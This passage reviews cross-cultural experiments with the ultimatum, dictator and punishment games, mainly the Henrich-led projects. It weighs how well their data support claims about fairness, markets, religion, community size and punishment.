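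The average offer was sometimes much larger than the income-maximising one. *Overview and Synthesis* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2004), a chapter of the book on the project, reports that the average Achuar offer was four times the income-maximising offer.

A selfish proposer might still offer more than this if he or she is risk-averse, meaning that he or she dislikes taking chances. Suppose responders always accept an offer of 40 out of 100 and accept an offer of 10 two times in three. Offering 40 gives the proposer a certain 60, while offering 10 gives 90 × 2/3 = 60 on average. A risk-averse proposer prefers the certain 60.

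To test this explanation, the researchers assumed that a proposer values an amount of money x at x^ρ, where ρ (rho) measures attitude to risk. A proposer with ρ = 1 cares only about the average payoff, and the further ρ falls below 1, the more they prefer certainty. For each group, the researchers calculated the ρ that would make the actual offers the best ones.

The risk aversion needed to explain the offers was too high to be believable. Among the groups whose offers were well above the income-maximising one, the least extreme value was for the Shona, with a ρ of about 0.13. A proposer with that value would be indifferent between 4 cents for certain and a 50% chance of 9 dollars. A standard estimate from laboratory gambles is 0.81, and someone with that value would swap the gamble for about 3.80 dollars. The researchers say that a person as cautious as the calculation requires could not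 cope with ordinary life.

The researchers also measured attitudes to risk directly by offering the Mapuche and the Sangu a series of gambles for real money. On average, people in both societies liked risk, and their attitude to it did not predict their offers. The evidence on offers is weak for the Mapuche, because the researchers had both a risk measure and an offer for only 17 people, too few to detect anything but a strong link.

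A related explanation does better: proposers did not know the refusal rates, and many people are cautious when they don't know the odds. The 1,000 rounds of bootstrapping give a range of estimates for the income-maximising offer, which can stand for the range of beliefs an uncertain proposer might hold. In six groups the average offer was a little above the highest estimate. It was 26 against 25 for the Machiguenga, 33.5 against 33 for the Mapuche and 44 against 40 for the Shona. The gap was wider for the Achuar, at 42 against 30. Henrich and colleagues conclude that people acted as if they had guessed the highest offer that anyone might refuse, assumed that someone would refuse it, and offered slightly more.

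Offers above the income-maximising one are therefore poor evidence of generosity, because a selfish proposer who overestimates the risk of refusal would make them too. Among the Mapuche, ten of the eleven proposers who could explain their offers said they feared refusal, and only one mentioned fairness. Dictator games are better evidence because the recipient cannot refuse. In these games, dividers gave 31 per cent among the Orma, 20 per cent among the Hadza and 32 per cent among the Tsimane. The Tsimane figure was 86 per cent of their average offer in the ultimatum game, and the Hadza figure was 60 per cent of theirs. Few or no dividers in these societies kept everything, which is the most common choice among students.

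### How well the data support the five conclusions

Of the five conclusions Henrich and colleagues drew from the project, the best supported is that the self-interest model failed in every society, though in different ways. In about half of the societies, responders took almost any offer, much as the model predicts and unlike students. But proposers did not commonly offer the smallest possible amount in any society. Even the Machiguenga, who came closest to the model, offered a quarter of the sum to people who would nearly always have taken less.

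They also concluded that behaviour varied more between these societies than earlier studies had found. Average offers ranged from 25 to 57 per cent, compared with about 36 to 48 per cent in the team's student comparison groups. But the wide range comes mostly from three societies, with Lamalera at the top and the Machiguenga and Quichua at the bottom. The other twelve averages lie between 33 and 48 per cent.

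Small samples also make it hard to rank the societies in the middle. The Machiguenga offers had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 14 points, which with 21 proposers gives a margin of error of about 6 points either way. The gap between the Machiguenga and the Los Angeles students is far too large to be due to chance, but the true average for the Mapuche, who offered 34, could easily be the same as for the Tsimane, who offered 37, or the Gnau, who offered 38.

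Offers also varied much more within societies than between them. A proposer's society accounted for only about 12 per cent of the variation in individual offers. Among the Hadza, for example, 20 per cent and half were both popular offers, so knowing that a proposer is Hadza does fairly little to help predict the offer.

According to the researchers, much of the variation in the averages correlates with market integration and with how much people's livelihoods depend on cooperating with others outside the family. This finding comes from regressions on the field researchers' own rankings, so it has weaker support than the differences it is meant to explain.

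The team's fourth conclusion, as worded in 2001, was that individuals' economic and demographic characteristics "do not explain behavior either within or across groups". By 2005 the team said only that these characteristics do not do so robustly. The later wording is safer. Age, sex, education and relative wealth did not predict offers across the whole sample once the researchers allowed for differences between societies, but there were exceptions within some societies. Orma who had worked for wages offered more than those who had not, and Tsimane men offered more than Tsimane women. The researchers had wealth data for only seven groups. Henrich and Smith point out that with samples as small as theirs, finding no effect shows only that a characteristic is probably not a powerful influence.

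The study's last conclusion is that people's choices in the games often resemble their daily lives. The Hadza, Aché, Au, Gnau and Lamalera are all examples. When a whaling crew in Lamalera brings in a large catch, one person carefully divides it into set portions for the harpooner, the crew, the sailmaker and others. The sum in the game was worth ten days' wages, so dividing it may have felt like dividing a whale.

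The researchers compared the offers with daily life after they had seen the results, which makes the comparison less convincing. An anthropologist who has lived with a people for years knows many of their customs and could probably have found one to explain either high or low offers. If the Hadza had offered half, their extensive sharing of meat would have seemed a good explanation.

A public goods game played by the Orma provides a better test. In this game, each player decides how much of their money to put into a common fund, which the experimenter enlarges and divides equally among all the players, whatever each gave. A selfish player gives nothing. Jean Ensminger ran the game with 24 Orma, who recognised it at once as a *harambee*, a collection that households make for a road or a school, and called it "the harambee game". They gave 58 per cent of their money on average.

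The Orma believe that richer households should give more to a real harambee, and wealthier players did give more in the game they had likened to one. Wealth had no such effect on their offers in the ultimatum game, which they had not connected with the harambee. The resemblance the players noticed led to a specific pattern of giving, and the project found nothing as specific for the ultimatum game.

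## Did the differences hold when the study was repeated?

When researchers repeated the games with a stricter procedure, societies differed about as much as before, but some societies that took part in both rounds behaved differently the second time. Several members of the first project and some new recruits did the fieldwork between 2001 and 2005. Barr, Wallace and colleagues (2009) explain in *Homo Æqualis* that critics had pointed to differences in method between the first round's sites. It was also hard to tell why offers varied in that round, because responders refused so few of them.

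Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues (2010), in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, report results for 2,148 people in fifteen populations. Ten of the populations were new, including herders in Kenya, fishing villages in Colombia, two hunting peoples in Siberia and employees of small firms in Accra, Ghana. The team chose sites largely by where experienced researchers could work, so the fifteen populations are varied but do not represent the world's population.

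### What the researchers changed

In the first round, researchers had some freedom in how they presented the game, and Kim Hill compared it to sharing meat when he explained it to the Aché. In the second round, they all used the same neutrally worded script. An assistant who did not know the game translated the script into the local language, and another translated it back so that the researchers could find mistakes. Players at every site divided real cash worth about a day's local wage, whereas the sum in Lamalera had been worth ten days' wages in the first round.

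Recruitment was more systematic in the second round. Researchers drew adults at random from lists of residents, and almost everyone they invited came. This matters because people who are slow to volunteer can behave differently, as Henrich and Henrich found on Yasawa, an island in Fiji. They describe their games there in *Fairness Without Punishment*, a chapter of the 2014 book on the second round that Ensminger and Joseph Henrich edited. They ran short of players for their last session, so their assistants persuaded reluctant villagers to come. Offers in that session were lower in both the dictator and the ultimatum game.

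Each player heard the rules in a group and then alone, with coins or notes laid out to show who would get what. Before playing, they had to work out the payoffs correctly in two examples in a row. Some people needed many more examples than others, but the number they needed did not predict their decisions. The protocol also banned deception, so researchers could not show responders invented offers the way Michael Alvard had in Lamalera.

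To get more data on refusals, the team used the strategy method. In a pilot in rural Missouri, some responders thought a refusal would push the proposer into offering more. The experimenter therefore wrote down the proposer's offer in later sessions and laid the paper face down in front of the responder, to remind them that the offer was already fixed.

The first round included dictator games in only three societies, which made it hard to separate generosity from fear of refusal. In the second round, all fifteen populations played the dictator game, fourteen played the ultimatum game and twelve played the third-party punishment game. In most places the same people played the dictator game in the morning and the ultimatum game in the afternoon, in the same role but with a new partner.

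This order creates a problem of its own, because a proposer who has just given away 30 per cent may do so again. Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues reply that nearly every site used the same order, and that students who played the games in this order made typical ultimatum offers. Their reply works for comparisons between populations within the second round, but it is weaker for comparisons with the first round, when most people played only the ultimatum game.

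The researchers also took precautions against collusion. In separate experiments after the first round, young activists in some villages had told everyone to offer half, and nearly everyone did. The experimenters noticed immediately, because players announced their choices without hesitation and offers lacked their usual spread, and they threw out the data. In the second round, assistants kept waiting players from discussing the game, and the researchers did not tell a village on the first day that there would be another day of games.

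### Offers in the second round

The table lists the populations by how much responders demanded. All figures are averages, as a percentage of the sum. The minimum and highest acceptable offers come from the responders' schedules in the ultimatum game. The last column gives the lowest offer that onlookers in the third-party punishment game would not fine. The highest acceptable offers are from Barr and colleagues, and the other figures are from Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues.

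| Population | Dictator offer | Ultimatum offer | Minimum acceptable offer | Highest acceptable offer | Lowest offer not fined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gusii, farmers, Kenya | 33 | 40 | 38 | 100 | 41 |
| Maragoli, farmers, Kenya | 35 | 25 | 30 | 100 | 33 |
| Rural Missouri, United States | 47 | 48 | 28 | not asked | not played |
| Sursurunga, forest gardeners, Papua New Guinea | 41 | 51 | 25 | 83 | 10 |
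| Au, forest gardeners and foragers, Papua New Guinea | 41 | 44 | 20 | 93 | 31 |
| Dolgan and Nganasan, hunters and fishers, Siberia | 37 | 43 | 17 | 98 | not played |
| Hadza, foragers, Tanzania | 26 | 26 | 17 | 100 | 8 |
| Accra, city workers, Ghana | 42 | 44 | 13 | 88 | 28 |
| Sanquianga, fishing villages, Colombia | 47 | 48 | 12 | 88 | 24 |
| Isanga, village near a city, Tanzania | 36 | 38 | 7 | 98 | 33 |
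| Shuar, forest gardeners, Ecuador | 35 | 37 | 7 | 98 | 19 |
| Tsimane, forest gardeners and foragers, Bolivia | 26 | 27 | 7 | 100 | 4 |
| Yasawa, gardeners and fishers, Fiji | 35 | 40 | 7 | 95 | 4 |
| Samburu, herders, Kenya | 40 | 35 | 6 | 97 | 19 |
| Orma, herders, Kenya | 42 | not played | not played | not played | not played |

Mean ultimatum offers ranged from 25 per cent among the Maragoli to 51 per cent among the Sursurunga, and mean dictator offers from 26 to 47 per cent. The range of ultimatum offers is nearly as wide as in the first round, when it was 25 to 57 per cent. The earlier range was wide mostly because of Lamalera, the Machiguenga and the Quichua. The team did not return to any of the three, so the similar spread in the repeat study came from other populations, tested under a common procedure.

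Most sites had only about 30 proposers, so the order of the populations in the middle of the range again means little.

Maragoli proposers offered 25 per cent on average in the ultimatum game, while responders on average would take no less than 30, so many pairs stood to get nothing. The same proposers had given 35 per cent a little earlier in the dictator game, where nobody could refuse. This is odd because a selfish person would offer more when the other player can refuse, and a fair-minded person would have no reason to offer less. The Samburu also offered less in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game, though the gap was smaller. Whatever the Maragoli proposers' reasons, their average offer is poor evidence of what they thought fair.

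The onlooker in the third-party punishment game did not make dividers more generous either. In most populations offers were lower than in the dictator game, and in Accra they fell from 42 to 28 per cent. Henrich and Henrich suggest that the prospect of a fine changes how people see the game and weakens their wish to be fair.

### The populations that took part twice

Five populations took part in both projects. The Orma played only the dictator game the second time. The two American samples are only loosely comparable, because Henrich had compared the Machiguenga with graduate students in Los Angeles, while the new players were adults from a small town. Ultimatum offers can therefore be compared directly only for the Hadza, the Tsimane and the Au.

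| Population | Ultimatum offer, first round | Ultimatum offer, second round | Dictator offer, first round | Dictator offer, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Au | 43 | 44 | not played | 41 |
| Hadza | 33 | 26 | 20 | 26 |
| Tsimane | 37 | 27 | 32 | 26 |
| Orma | 44 | not played | 31 | 42 |

The Au average hardly moved. The Hadza fall of 7 points is near the limit of what chance could produce in samples of this size, but the Tsimane fall of 10 points is too large for chance. One Tsimane group heard the instructions late in the day and had to go home and play the next morning, and another played on a Sunday straight after church. The researchers argue that talking overnight or attending a service would, if anything, raise offers, so these problems would make the fall harder to explain. Playing the dictator game first may have contributed to the fall, since Tsimane proposers offered almost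 exactly what they had given as dictators.

Responders were more consistent than proposers. The Tsimane refused none of 70 offers in the first round. In the second, their average minimum acceptable offer was 7 per cent, which means most would accept any offer above zero. The Hadza again refused low offers fairly often, and a few refused even half. The Au again made high offers and refused some that were above half.

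The 2010 paper's claim that the team replicated its earlier ultimatum results at four sites is therefore fair as a description of how people played, but less accurate for the size of the offers. Because an average offer can move by 10 points between two visits, finding that one people offers 37 per cent and another 43 is weak evidence of a real difference between them.

### Yasawa and the Shuar

On Yasawa, Henrich and Henrich asked 34 villagers which offers they would accept. Half was the only offer that nobody refused. About 15 per cent refused an offer of 10, and 12 per cent refused 90. An offer of nothing was refused by 29 per cent, and an offer of the whole sum by 20 per cent. They also ran the games with students at Emory University in Atlanta, where everyone refused an offer of nothing, over 40 per cent refused 10, and nobody refused anything above 40.

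The most surprising responses were to an offer of nothing, which costs the responder nothing to refuse. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, anyone at all averse to inequity would refuse, because accepting leaves the proposer with everything. Purely selfish people would be indifferent, so about half of them should refuse. Only 29 per cent of the Yasawans refused, a statistically significant difference from half. Henrich and Henrich suggest that the villagers cared more about the total paid to the pair, or about the other player, than about equality.

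Yasawan proposers would have earned the most, 77 per cent of the sum on average, by offering 10 per cent. Yet 46 per cent of them offered half, which earned them 50 per cent. Uncertainty about which offers would be refused probably doesn't explain this, because the villagers had known one another all their lives. The Emory students were mostly strangers to one another and still offered close to the amount that would have earned them the most.

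Interviews point to a shared norm. Seventeen of 19 villagers said that a proposer in the ultimatum game should give half, including some who had not done so themselves. Most said they would feel sad or angry if they received nothing, while five said they would accept it or not mind. But few would refuse the money to punish a breach of the norm, so it could not be inferred from their refusals alone.

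The Shuar, who live in the Amazon region of Ecuador, also rarely refused low offers. In *Economic Game Behavior Among the Shuar*, Barrett and Haley report that only 6 of 20 responders would refuse an offer of nothing. But about half of the onlookers in the third-party punishment game would pay to fine a divider who gave 0, 10 or 20 per cent. Cost cannot explain the difference, because refusing an offer of nothing is free, whereas a fine costs the onlooker a tenth of the sum. The contrast may not be reliable, since there were only fifteen onlookers and seven of them had already played the earlier games in another role.

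The Achuar can largely understand the Shuar language, and the two peoples share many customs. In the first round, the Achuar offered 43 per cent and the Shuar 37, but with 14 Achuar and 21 Shuar proposers, the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Populations that refuse low offers, and those that also refuse high ones

The Gusii and the Maragoli, who both farm in Kenya, were the strictest responders. Nearly all of them refused low offers, and none refused a high one. Gusii offers were also unusually uniform, with a standard deviation of about 5 points, compared with 16 for all the populations together. A strong norm would produce this pattern, but so would collusion, and the team lists a lack of variation in offers as one of its warning signs. The researchers found no evidence of collusion at any site, and Gusii players mostly gave 30 per cent in one game and offered 40 in the other,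 which does not look like a simple instruction to split equally. But the same researcher ran the games with both peoples, so the design gives no way to separate what they have in common from the effect of how he ran the sessions.

Refusals of hyper-fair offers were more widespread than the first round suggested. The team had added the Sursurunga, who live on an island far from the Au, to see whether another people in Papua New Guinea would refuse large offers, and the Sursurunga refused them more than any other group. But responders in Accra and among the Sanquianga of Colombia also refused some. The researchers had explained the refusals among the Au and Gnau by Melanesian customs of gift and debt, which do not extend to Ghana or Colombia.

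Barr and colleagues offer a more general explanation, a version of inequity aversion with a curved penalty. If the sum is 1, a player who receives x while the other receives y has the utility

U = x − (α/4) · (x − y)²

where α measures the dislike of inequality. Since the penalty grows with the square of the gap, a very unequal offer can be worth less than nothing even to the person it favours. With α = 2, a dictator gives 25 per cent, and a responder refuses offers below about 19 and accepts everything above. With α = 8, a dictator gives 44 per cent, and a responder refuses offers below about 30 and above about 82. The model thus predicts that people who give more as dictators will also refuse more of the high offers.

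This fits the upper end of the schedules well. In the four populations where nobody refused a high offer, dictators gave 35 per cent or less, and in the four that refused high offers most, they gave at least 41 per cent. It fits the lower end badly. Samburu dictators gave 40 per cent, which implies a minimum acceptable offer of about 27 per cent, but the average minimum was 6. Gusii dictators gave 33 per cent, which implies a minimum of about 22, but the average was 38. These are rough calculations from averages, but the errors are large and in opposite directions. Barr and colleagues find that the model explains most of their results, and attribute some of the failures to uncertainty and a taste for revenge.

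The figures also depend on how researchers reduce each person's eleven answers to one number. Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues looked only at offers up to half, and left out people whose answers gave no clear threshold in that range. Most of those people had refused every offer up to and including half. Barr and colleagues kept them, and recorded the lowest offer each person accepted, however high. Their method raises the average for the Sursurunga from 25 to 37 per cent and for the Hadza from 17 to 25. The table above omits some of the most demanding responders.

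### Is punishment universal?

The team first published its findings on punishment in *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (2006), by Henrich, Ziker and others. The team found that every population contained some people who would pay to punish unequal behaviour, and more did so as the inequality grew. The amount of punishment varied a great deal between populations, and those that punished more were also more altruistic.

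Later papers, such as *norm violations and punishments across human societies*, cite the paper when they describe the punishment of norm violations as a human universal. The evidence from the games is more limited than "universal" suggests. On Yasawa, only a third of onlookers would fine a divider who gave nothing, and the Tsimane and the Hadza also fined very little. People in these societies may well punish in other ways, such as gossip, that an anonymous game cannot record.

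The team's 2010 averages show a weak link between punishment and altruism. Across the twelve populations that played both games, the correlation between the average dictator offer and the lowest offer that onlookers left unfined is about 0.36, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. With twelve cases, chance could easily produce that figure. Across fourteen populations, the correlation between the average dictator offer and the minimum acceptable offer in the ultimatum game is only about 0.12. The Gusii punished more than anyone but gave a third as dictators, while the Sursurunga gave 41 per cent and rarely fined anybody.

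### Are people in industrialised societies at the extreme?

Henrich and the psychologists Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan have claimed that people in industrialised societies lie at the extreme of the range of human behaviour. If they are right about bargaining, players from these societies should be at or near one end of the second-round table.

The Missouri adults gave an average of 47 per cent in the dictator game, as much as any population, and their average ultimatum offer of 48 per cent was second only to that of the Sursurunga. But the Sanquianga, who live by fishing and gathering shellfish in a mangrove forest, had the same two averages. The Missouri dictator figure also comes from only fifteen people, who played in the pilot before the team had settled the procedure. The workers in Accra, the other population that bought all its food, offered 44 per cent in the ultimatum game and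 had a minimum acceptable offer of 13 per cent, which is close to the average for all populations.

Students, the usual subjects of such experiments, look even less extreme. Emory students gave 32 per cent as dictators, less than every population except the Hadza and the Tsimane. They offered 41 per cent in the ultimatum game, in the middle of the range. Oosterbeek and colleagues found a similar average of 40 per cent in a collection of results mostly from industrialised countries.

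The evidence supports the claim better for refusals. The meta-analyses that Schank and Miller summarised put the average minimum acceptable offer at 27 per cent, while the second-round average was 16. Only the Missouri adults and two farming peoples in Kenya, the Gusii and the Maragoli, were above 27. So people in industrialised countries do refuse more than most of the populations in the study.

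In the 2010 paper, Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues conclude more cautiously that experiments in industrialised populations may not provide direct insight into human nature. That conclusion depends only on large differences between populations, not on where students fall within the range. For example, no Emory student refused an offer above 40 per cent, so a study of those students alone would have missed the refusal of hyper-fair offers.

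## Why do some societies offer more than others?

The researchers who ran both rounds of games explained the differences in much the same way each time, saying that people who live by buying and selling learn to treat strangers fairly. Their evidence comes from comparing a small number of societies, and it is weaker for the ultimatum game than for the dictator game.

### Ranking the first fifteen societies

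Before analysing the first round's offers, the field researchers ranked the societies they had studied on several features of daily life. For each feature, they discussed what it meant, then stood in a line. Each researcher compared their society with those of the two people beside them and swapped places if necessary, until nobody needed to move.

The ranking for payoffs to cooperation shows how much people's livelihoods depend on working with others outside the immediate family. The Machiguenga and the Tsimane ranked near the bottom because each family can support itself, and the whale hunters of Lamalera ranked highest. The ranking for market integration shows how often people trade. The Hadza ranked low because their lives would change little if markets disappeared, and the Orma ranked high because they sell livestock and work for wages. Henrich and colleagues averaged market integration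 with settlement size and political complexity, which were closely correlated with it, into a single market index.

They used a regression, which finds the weights that best predict one quantity from others. If C is a society's score for cooperation, from 1 to 7, and M is its score on the market index, from about 1 to 10, the result is

average offer (%) = 26.1 + 2.1 × C + 1.2 × M

For Lamalera, with C = 7 and M = 9, this predicts an average offer of about 52 per cent, but the actual average was 57. For the Machiguenga, with C = 1 and M = 4.5, it predicts about 34 per cent, but the actual average was 26. Together the two scores explain 47 per cent of the variance in average offers, after adjusting for the small improvement in fit that comes from adding any predictor, even a useless one.

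### Why the share fell from 68 per cent to 47

The first report of the results, in 2001, gave the share as 68 per cent. Adjustment would lower that only to about 63 per cent, so it can't explain much of the difference. Some of the data also changed between the two papers, including the average Aché offer.

The 2005 paper does not explain the change, and its tables don't fit its regression well. Repeating the calculation with the scores and average offers in those tables gives a share of about 70 per cent, or 66 after adjustment, which is close to the 2001 figure. The two scores also correlate at about 0.28 in the tables but 0.04 in the text. A footnote seems to give cooperation alone a share of 60 per cent, which is impossible if both scores together explain only 47. The published regression therefore probably used somewhat different numbers from the tables.

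Using the figures in the tables instead of the published regression affects the case for markets more than the case for cooperation. In the published regression, a link with markets as strong as the one observed would arise by chance less than 3 per cent of the time if there were no real link. With the figures in the tables, the chance is nearly 10 per cent. Cooperation is the better predictor in both versions. For example, the Achuar and the Quichua, who live side by side in Ecuador, both rank near the bottom for markets, but the Achuar rank much higher for cooperation and offered 43 per cent, compared with the Quichua's 25 per cent.

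### What a regression on so few societies can show

The regression has 17 data points because the researchers counted Sangu farmers and herders separately, and also split the Shona into two groups. These data points are not really independent. For example, Sangu people often switch between farming and herding during their lives, and the two Sangu groups made almost identical offers.

With so few cases, one unusual society can change the result a good deal. Leaving out Lamalera lowers the share in the recalculation from 70 to about 61 per cent, so the pattern doesn't depend on Lamalera alone, but the size of the share is uncertain.

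To check whether small mistakes in the rankings would change the result, Henrich and colleagues swapped each pair of societies that were next to each other in the rankings and reran the regression. The estimates stayed much the same. This check would not reveal a bias that affected many rankings at once. For example, researchers who remembered generous offers might have ranked their societies too high. The team tested for this bias in the political complexity rankings by having two people each rank the societies: Henrich, who knew the results of the games, and Allen Johnson, an outside expert who did not. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.9.

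A harder problem is that societies with more trade also differ in many other ways. Across the groups, market integration correlated at 0.93 with how often people deal with strangers, 0.91 with political complexity and 0.73 with settlement size. The regression can't show which of these matters. It also can't show whether trade makes people fairer or fairness makes trade easier, and Henrich and colleagues say they have no way of knowing.

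### Counting the calories people buy

In the second round, the team replaced the ranking of markets with an estimate of the percentage of calories each household bought rather than farmed, hunted or fished. They then averaged these figures for each community. The Hadza bought none of their food, while people in Accra and rural Missouri bought all of it.

Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues then used this measure to predict individual offers, along with whether the person followed a world religion (in practice, Christianity or Islam). They controlled for age, sex, education, income, wealth, household size and community size. The table shows how much higher the offers were, in percentage points of the sum.

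| Game | 20 points more of calories bought | Following a world religion | Buying all food and following a world religion, compared with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 3.4 | 6.4 | 23 |
| Ultimatum | 2.0 | 10.4 | 20 |
| Third-party punishment | 2.2 | 0.5 | 11 |

The link with bought food holds in all three games, and it remains when the researchers control for continent and allow for people in the same population possibly behaving alike. But the full model explains only 10 to 14 per cent of the variation in individual offers, so two people with similar incomes, religions and shopping habits may still offer very different amounts.

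The share of calories that people buy explains 52 per cent of the variation in average dictator offers across the fifteen populations, but only about 19 per cent of the variation in average ultimatum offers across the fourteen that played that game. Chance could easily produce a link as weak as the second. In the ultimatum game, the Au bought 1 per cent of their calories and offered 44 per cent on average, the Sursurunga bought 24 per cent and offered 51, and the Maragoli bought 43 per cent and offered 25.

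Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues point out that including a second people from Papua New Guinea makes the sample unrepresentative. Leaving out the Sursurunga raises the share of variation explained in dictator offers to 58 per cent, and leaving out the Au raises it to 71 per cent. But these two peoples are the clearest exceptions to the theory, and any theory fits better when an exception is removed.

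The second-round regressions also leave out payoffs to cooperation, which was the better predictor in the first round, so the repeat study supports the link with markets but does not test the link with cooperation.

### The weak evidence on religion

Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues suggest that religions with a moral code, the threat of hell and regular shared rituals may have spread because they helped large societies to cooperate. If so, believers would treat strangers more fairly.

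The data are poorly suited to testing whether religion affects offers. In eight of the fifteen populations every participant followed a world religion, and among the Hadza nobody did. The Hadza also bought no food and lived in the smallest communities, so the effect of religion is hard to separate from other features of their lives. When the researchers controlled for continent, the link between religion and offers disappeared. They call any conclusion about religion "quite tentative".

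### Norms for dealing with strangers

The researchers begin their explanation with the fact that many different rules of division can be stable, just as every division in the ultimatum game can be a Nash equilibrium. Fairness norms can therefore differ between groups and still persist.

People have good reasons to deal fairly with relatives and neighbours, because they will meet again and others will hear how they behaved. A trader dealing with a stranger has neither safeguard, and if both expect to be cheated, they may not trade at all. According to Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues, groups whose members learned to treat strangers fairly were able to trade more and grow larger. Their norms then spread as other groups copied them or were conquered. Children in these groups learn the norm by imitating others and eventually come to value it for its own sake.

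The games involve cash and an unknown partner, like a purchase from a stranger. On this account, players who grew up with markets apply the norms they use there, while players who rarely deal with strangers have no such norms and keep more for themselves.

Some researchers think instead that people are fair to strangers in anonymous games because they misapply instincts that evolved in small bands, where almost every partner was a relative or someone they would meet again. Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues object that this doesn't explain why offers vary so much, or why people in the smallest communities, whose lives are most like those of early humans, are among the least generous to strangers.

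Proposers in market societies do not seem to offer more just because they expect more refusals. When the researchers added each population's average minimum acceptable offer to the regression, the effect of bought calories did not change. The link with markets was also strongest in the dictator game, where the recipient can't refuse.

### Larger communities and more punishment

The theory also predicts that more people will be willing to punish unfairness in larger communities, even when doing so leaves them worse off. In a village of a hundred people, everyone hears about a cheat, so gossip may be enough to keep people fair. In a town, the news reaches only some of the people who will deal with the cheat, so more people have to be willing to punish unfairness themselves.

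In the regressions, people in larger communities punished more. The most common predicted minimum acceptable offer was zero for a community of 50 and half the sum for a community of 5,000. Community size was the number of people in the village or camp, and the analysis excluded Accra because its participants came from small firms.

Across the thirteen populations, average community size has a correlation of about 0.58 with the average minimum acceptable offer in the ultimatum game, but this result seems to depend heavily on two peoples. The Gusii and the Maragoli of Kenya had by far the largest communities, at around 4,000 people, and were also the strictest responders. Without them, the correlation is close to zero. The evidence from the third-party punishment game is stronger. Without the same two peoples, the correlation between community size and the lowest offer that onlookers left unfined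 is still about 0.57, although it rests on only nine populations.

These comparisons of averages leave out the researchers' other controls, so they don't refute the regressions, but they show how much of the evidence comes from one part of Kenya.

### A single taste for equality

Barr and colleagues used the second-round data to ask whether people in different societies differ only in how much they dislike inequality. If so, how a society plays one game should be enough to predict how it plays the others.

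In their model, where α measures the dislike of inequality, someone with α = 1 gives nothing as a dictator but offers about 13 per cent in the ultimatum game, because a responder with the same α would refuse anything lower. With α = 2, a dictator gives 25 per cent, which is more than a responder demands, so the ultimatum offer is also 25 per cent. The model therefore predicts that the threat of refusal raises only the least generous players' offers.

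Barr and colleagues found that players who had given 0 or 10 per cent as dictators offered about 23 percentage points more in the ultimatum game, while the rest barely changed their offers. Across societies, average ultimatum offers increased almost one for one with average dictator offers. No society's average offer in the ultimatum or third-party punishment game differed from the model's prediction by more than chance could explain. With such small samples, however, this test would detect only fairly large errors.

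The model does not correctly predict refusals of low offers, as the Samburu and Gusii figures showed. But societies that demanded more as responders also fined more as onlookers, which suggests that willingness to punish varies separately from the taste for equality. A taste for revenge could explain this if the Gusii approved of revenge and most other societies disapproved, as Barr and colleagues suspect, but they had evidence of these attitudes only for Yasawa.

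This test is largely compatible with the explanation based on markets. Barr and colleagues describe what differs between people, while the market theory is a proposed explanation of how that difference arose, and markets could strengthen the taste for equality. In both analyses, offers and punishment also need separate explanations.

Some of the behaviour fits neither account. Four Sursurunga responders refused anything less than the whole sum and said afterwards that they wanted "all or nothing". Their neighbours knew them as difficult people who might use sorcery against anyone who crossed them. The Maragoli who offered less in the ultimatum game than they had given in the dictator game were mostly poorer people. The researcher who ran those sessions reported that they were very long and that some players became angry. The Maragoli had also just lived through a severe drought, and AIDS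 had left almost 30 per cent of the participants widowed.

### Individualism and collectivism

There is little support for the idea that offers are higher in collectivist societies because people there share, while people in individualist ones look after themselves. National scores for individualism did not predict offers in the meta-analysis by Oosterbeek and colleagues, though scores for whole countries are a poor guide to a village in the Amazon. In the second round of experiments, adults in rural Missouri were among the most generous players, even though the United States is an individualist country.

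Collectivism may affect how people treat acquaintances more than how they treat strangers. Henrich and colleagues cite a 1997 experiment by Kachelmeier and Shehata in which students in Canada, mainland China and Hong Kong played a public goods game. When players had less anonymity, the Chinese students, especially those from the mainland, cooperated much more, but the Canadians' cooperation did not change. The ultimatum game is usually anonymous, so it could miss such a difference.

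### Evolutionary models

Researchers use evolutionary models to study how generosity could have arisen. They simulate a population whose members play the ultimatum game, have offspring in proportion to their success, and pass on their strategies. Many of these models produce generous offers but do not explain why people offer much more than responders demand. Slightly lower offers would usually still be accepted and earn the proposer more, so this gap should close over time.

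Schank and Miller (2026) built an agent-based model, a simulation of many individuals, to explain the gap. The agents live in small groups and play one game per period with another member of their group. To have a child, an agent must collect a certain amount of resources and wait a minimum time after its last birth. For humans, this wait would be about three years, to allow for pregnancy and nursing.

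The required amount is m × μ/2, where m is the number of games in the waiting period and μ is the average sum at stake. With 150 games and an average sum of 10, this is 750, which is what an agent earns if every division is equal and nobody refuses. An agent that collects 900 still has to wait the full 150 periods. It can carry the surplus over, but not use it to bring the next birth forward. This reduces the reward for stingy offers, while a refused offer still sets the agent back.

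In the simulations, generous offers and a gap between offers and demands both evolved reliably only when the agents lived in groups and had to wait between births. The waiting time made little difference in large populations where any agent could meet any other.

Schank and Miller say their model may help to explain why societies differ, but they built it to match data pooled from many experiments. To explain why one people offers 25 and another 50, researchers would need to show that the two differ in group structure or birth spacing as the model requires. The model's agents also inherit their strategies genetically. Schank and Miller cite research in which genes explained 42 per cent of the variation in responders' behaviour, but this figure describes differences between individuals and does not show that genes cause the differences between societies. They leave social learning, which is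 central to the market theory, for future models.

### Does trade make people fairer?

Markets and fairness could be linked because trade makes people fairer, because fair people trade more, or because something else causes both. To tell these explanations apart, Henrich and colleagues looked at distance to the market among the Tsimane, the Au and the Gnau, reasoning that distance affects how much people trade but is not a result of how fair they are. Distance did not predict offers in any of the three societies.

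Differences between individuals in the first round also gave little support to the theory that trade makes people fairer. On that theory, people who work for wages or grow crops for sale might be expected to offer more than their neighbours. Wage work had no significant relation to ultimatum offers in six societies, and the Orma were the only clear exception. Machiguenga who used more land for cash crops offered somewhat more, but the relation was only marginally significant. Among the Au, people with more land for growing their own food offered more, the opposite of what the theory would suggest. Tsimane who spoke better Spanish, and so could deal more easily with outsiders, did not offer more once the researchers controlled for other characteristics.

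The second round did not repeat this kind of test. The researchers chose not to use fixed effects, which would have compared people only with others in the same community or population. They reasoned that norms belong to groups, so a farmer who never goes to market may still learn a market norm from neighbours who do. This argument is reasonable and would explain why individual differences predict so little. But it also means that the strongest evidence for the theory comes from comparing whole societies, which differ in much more than trade.

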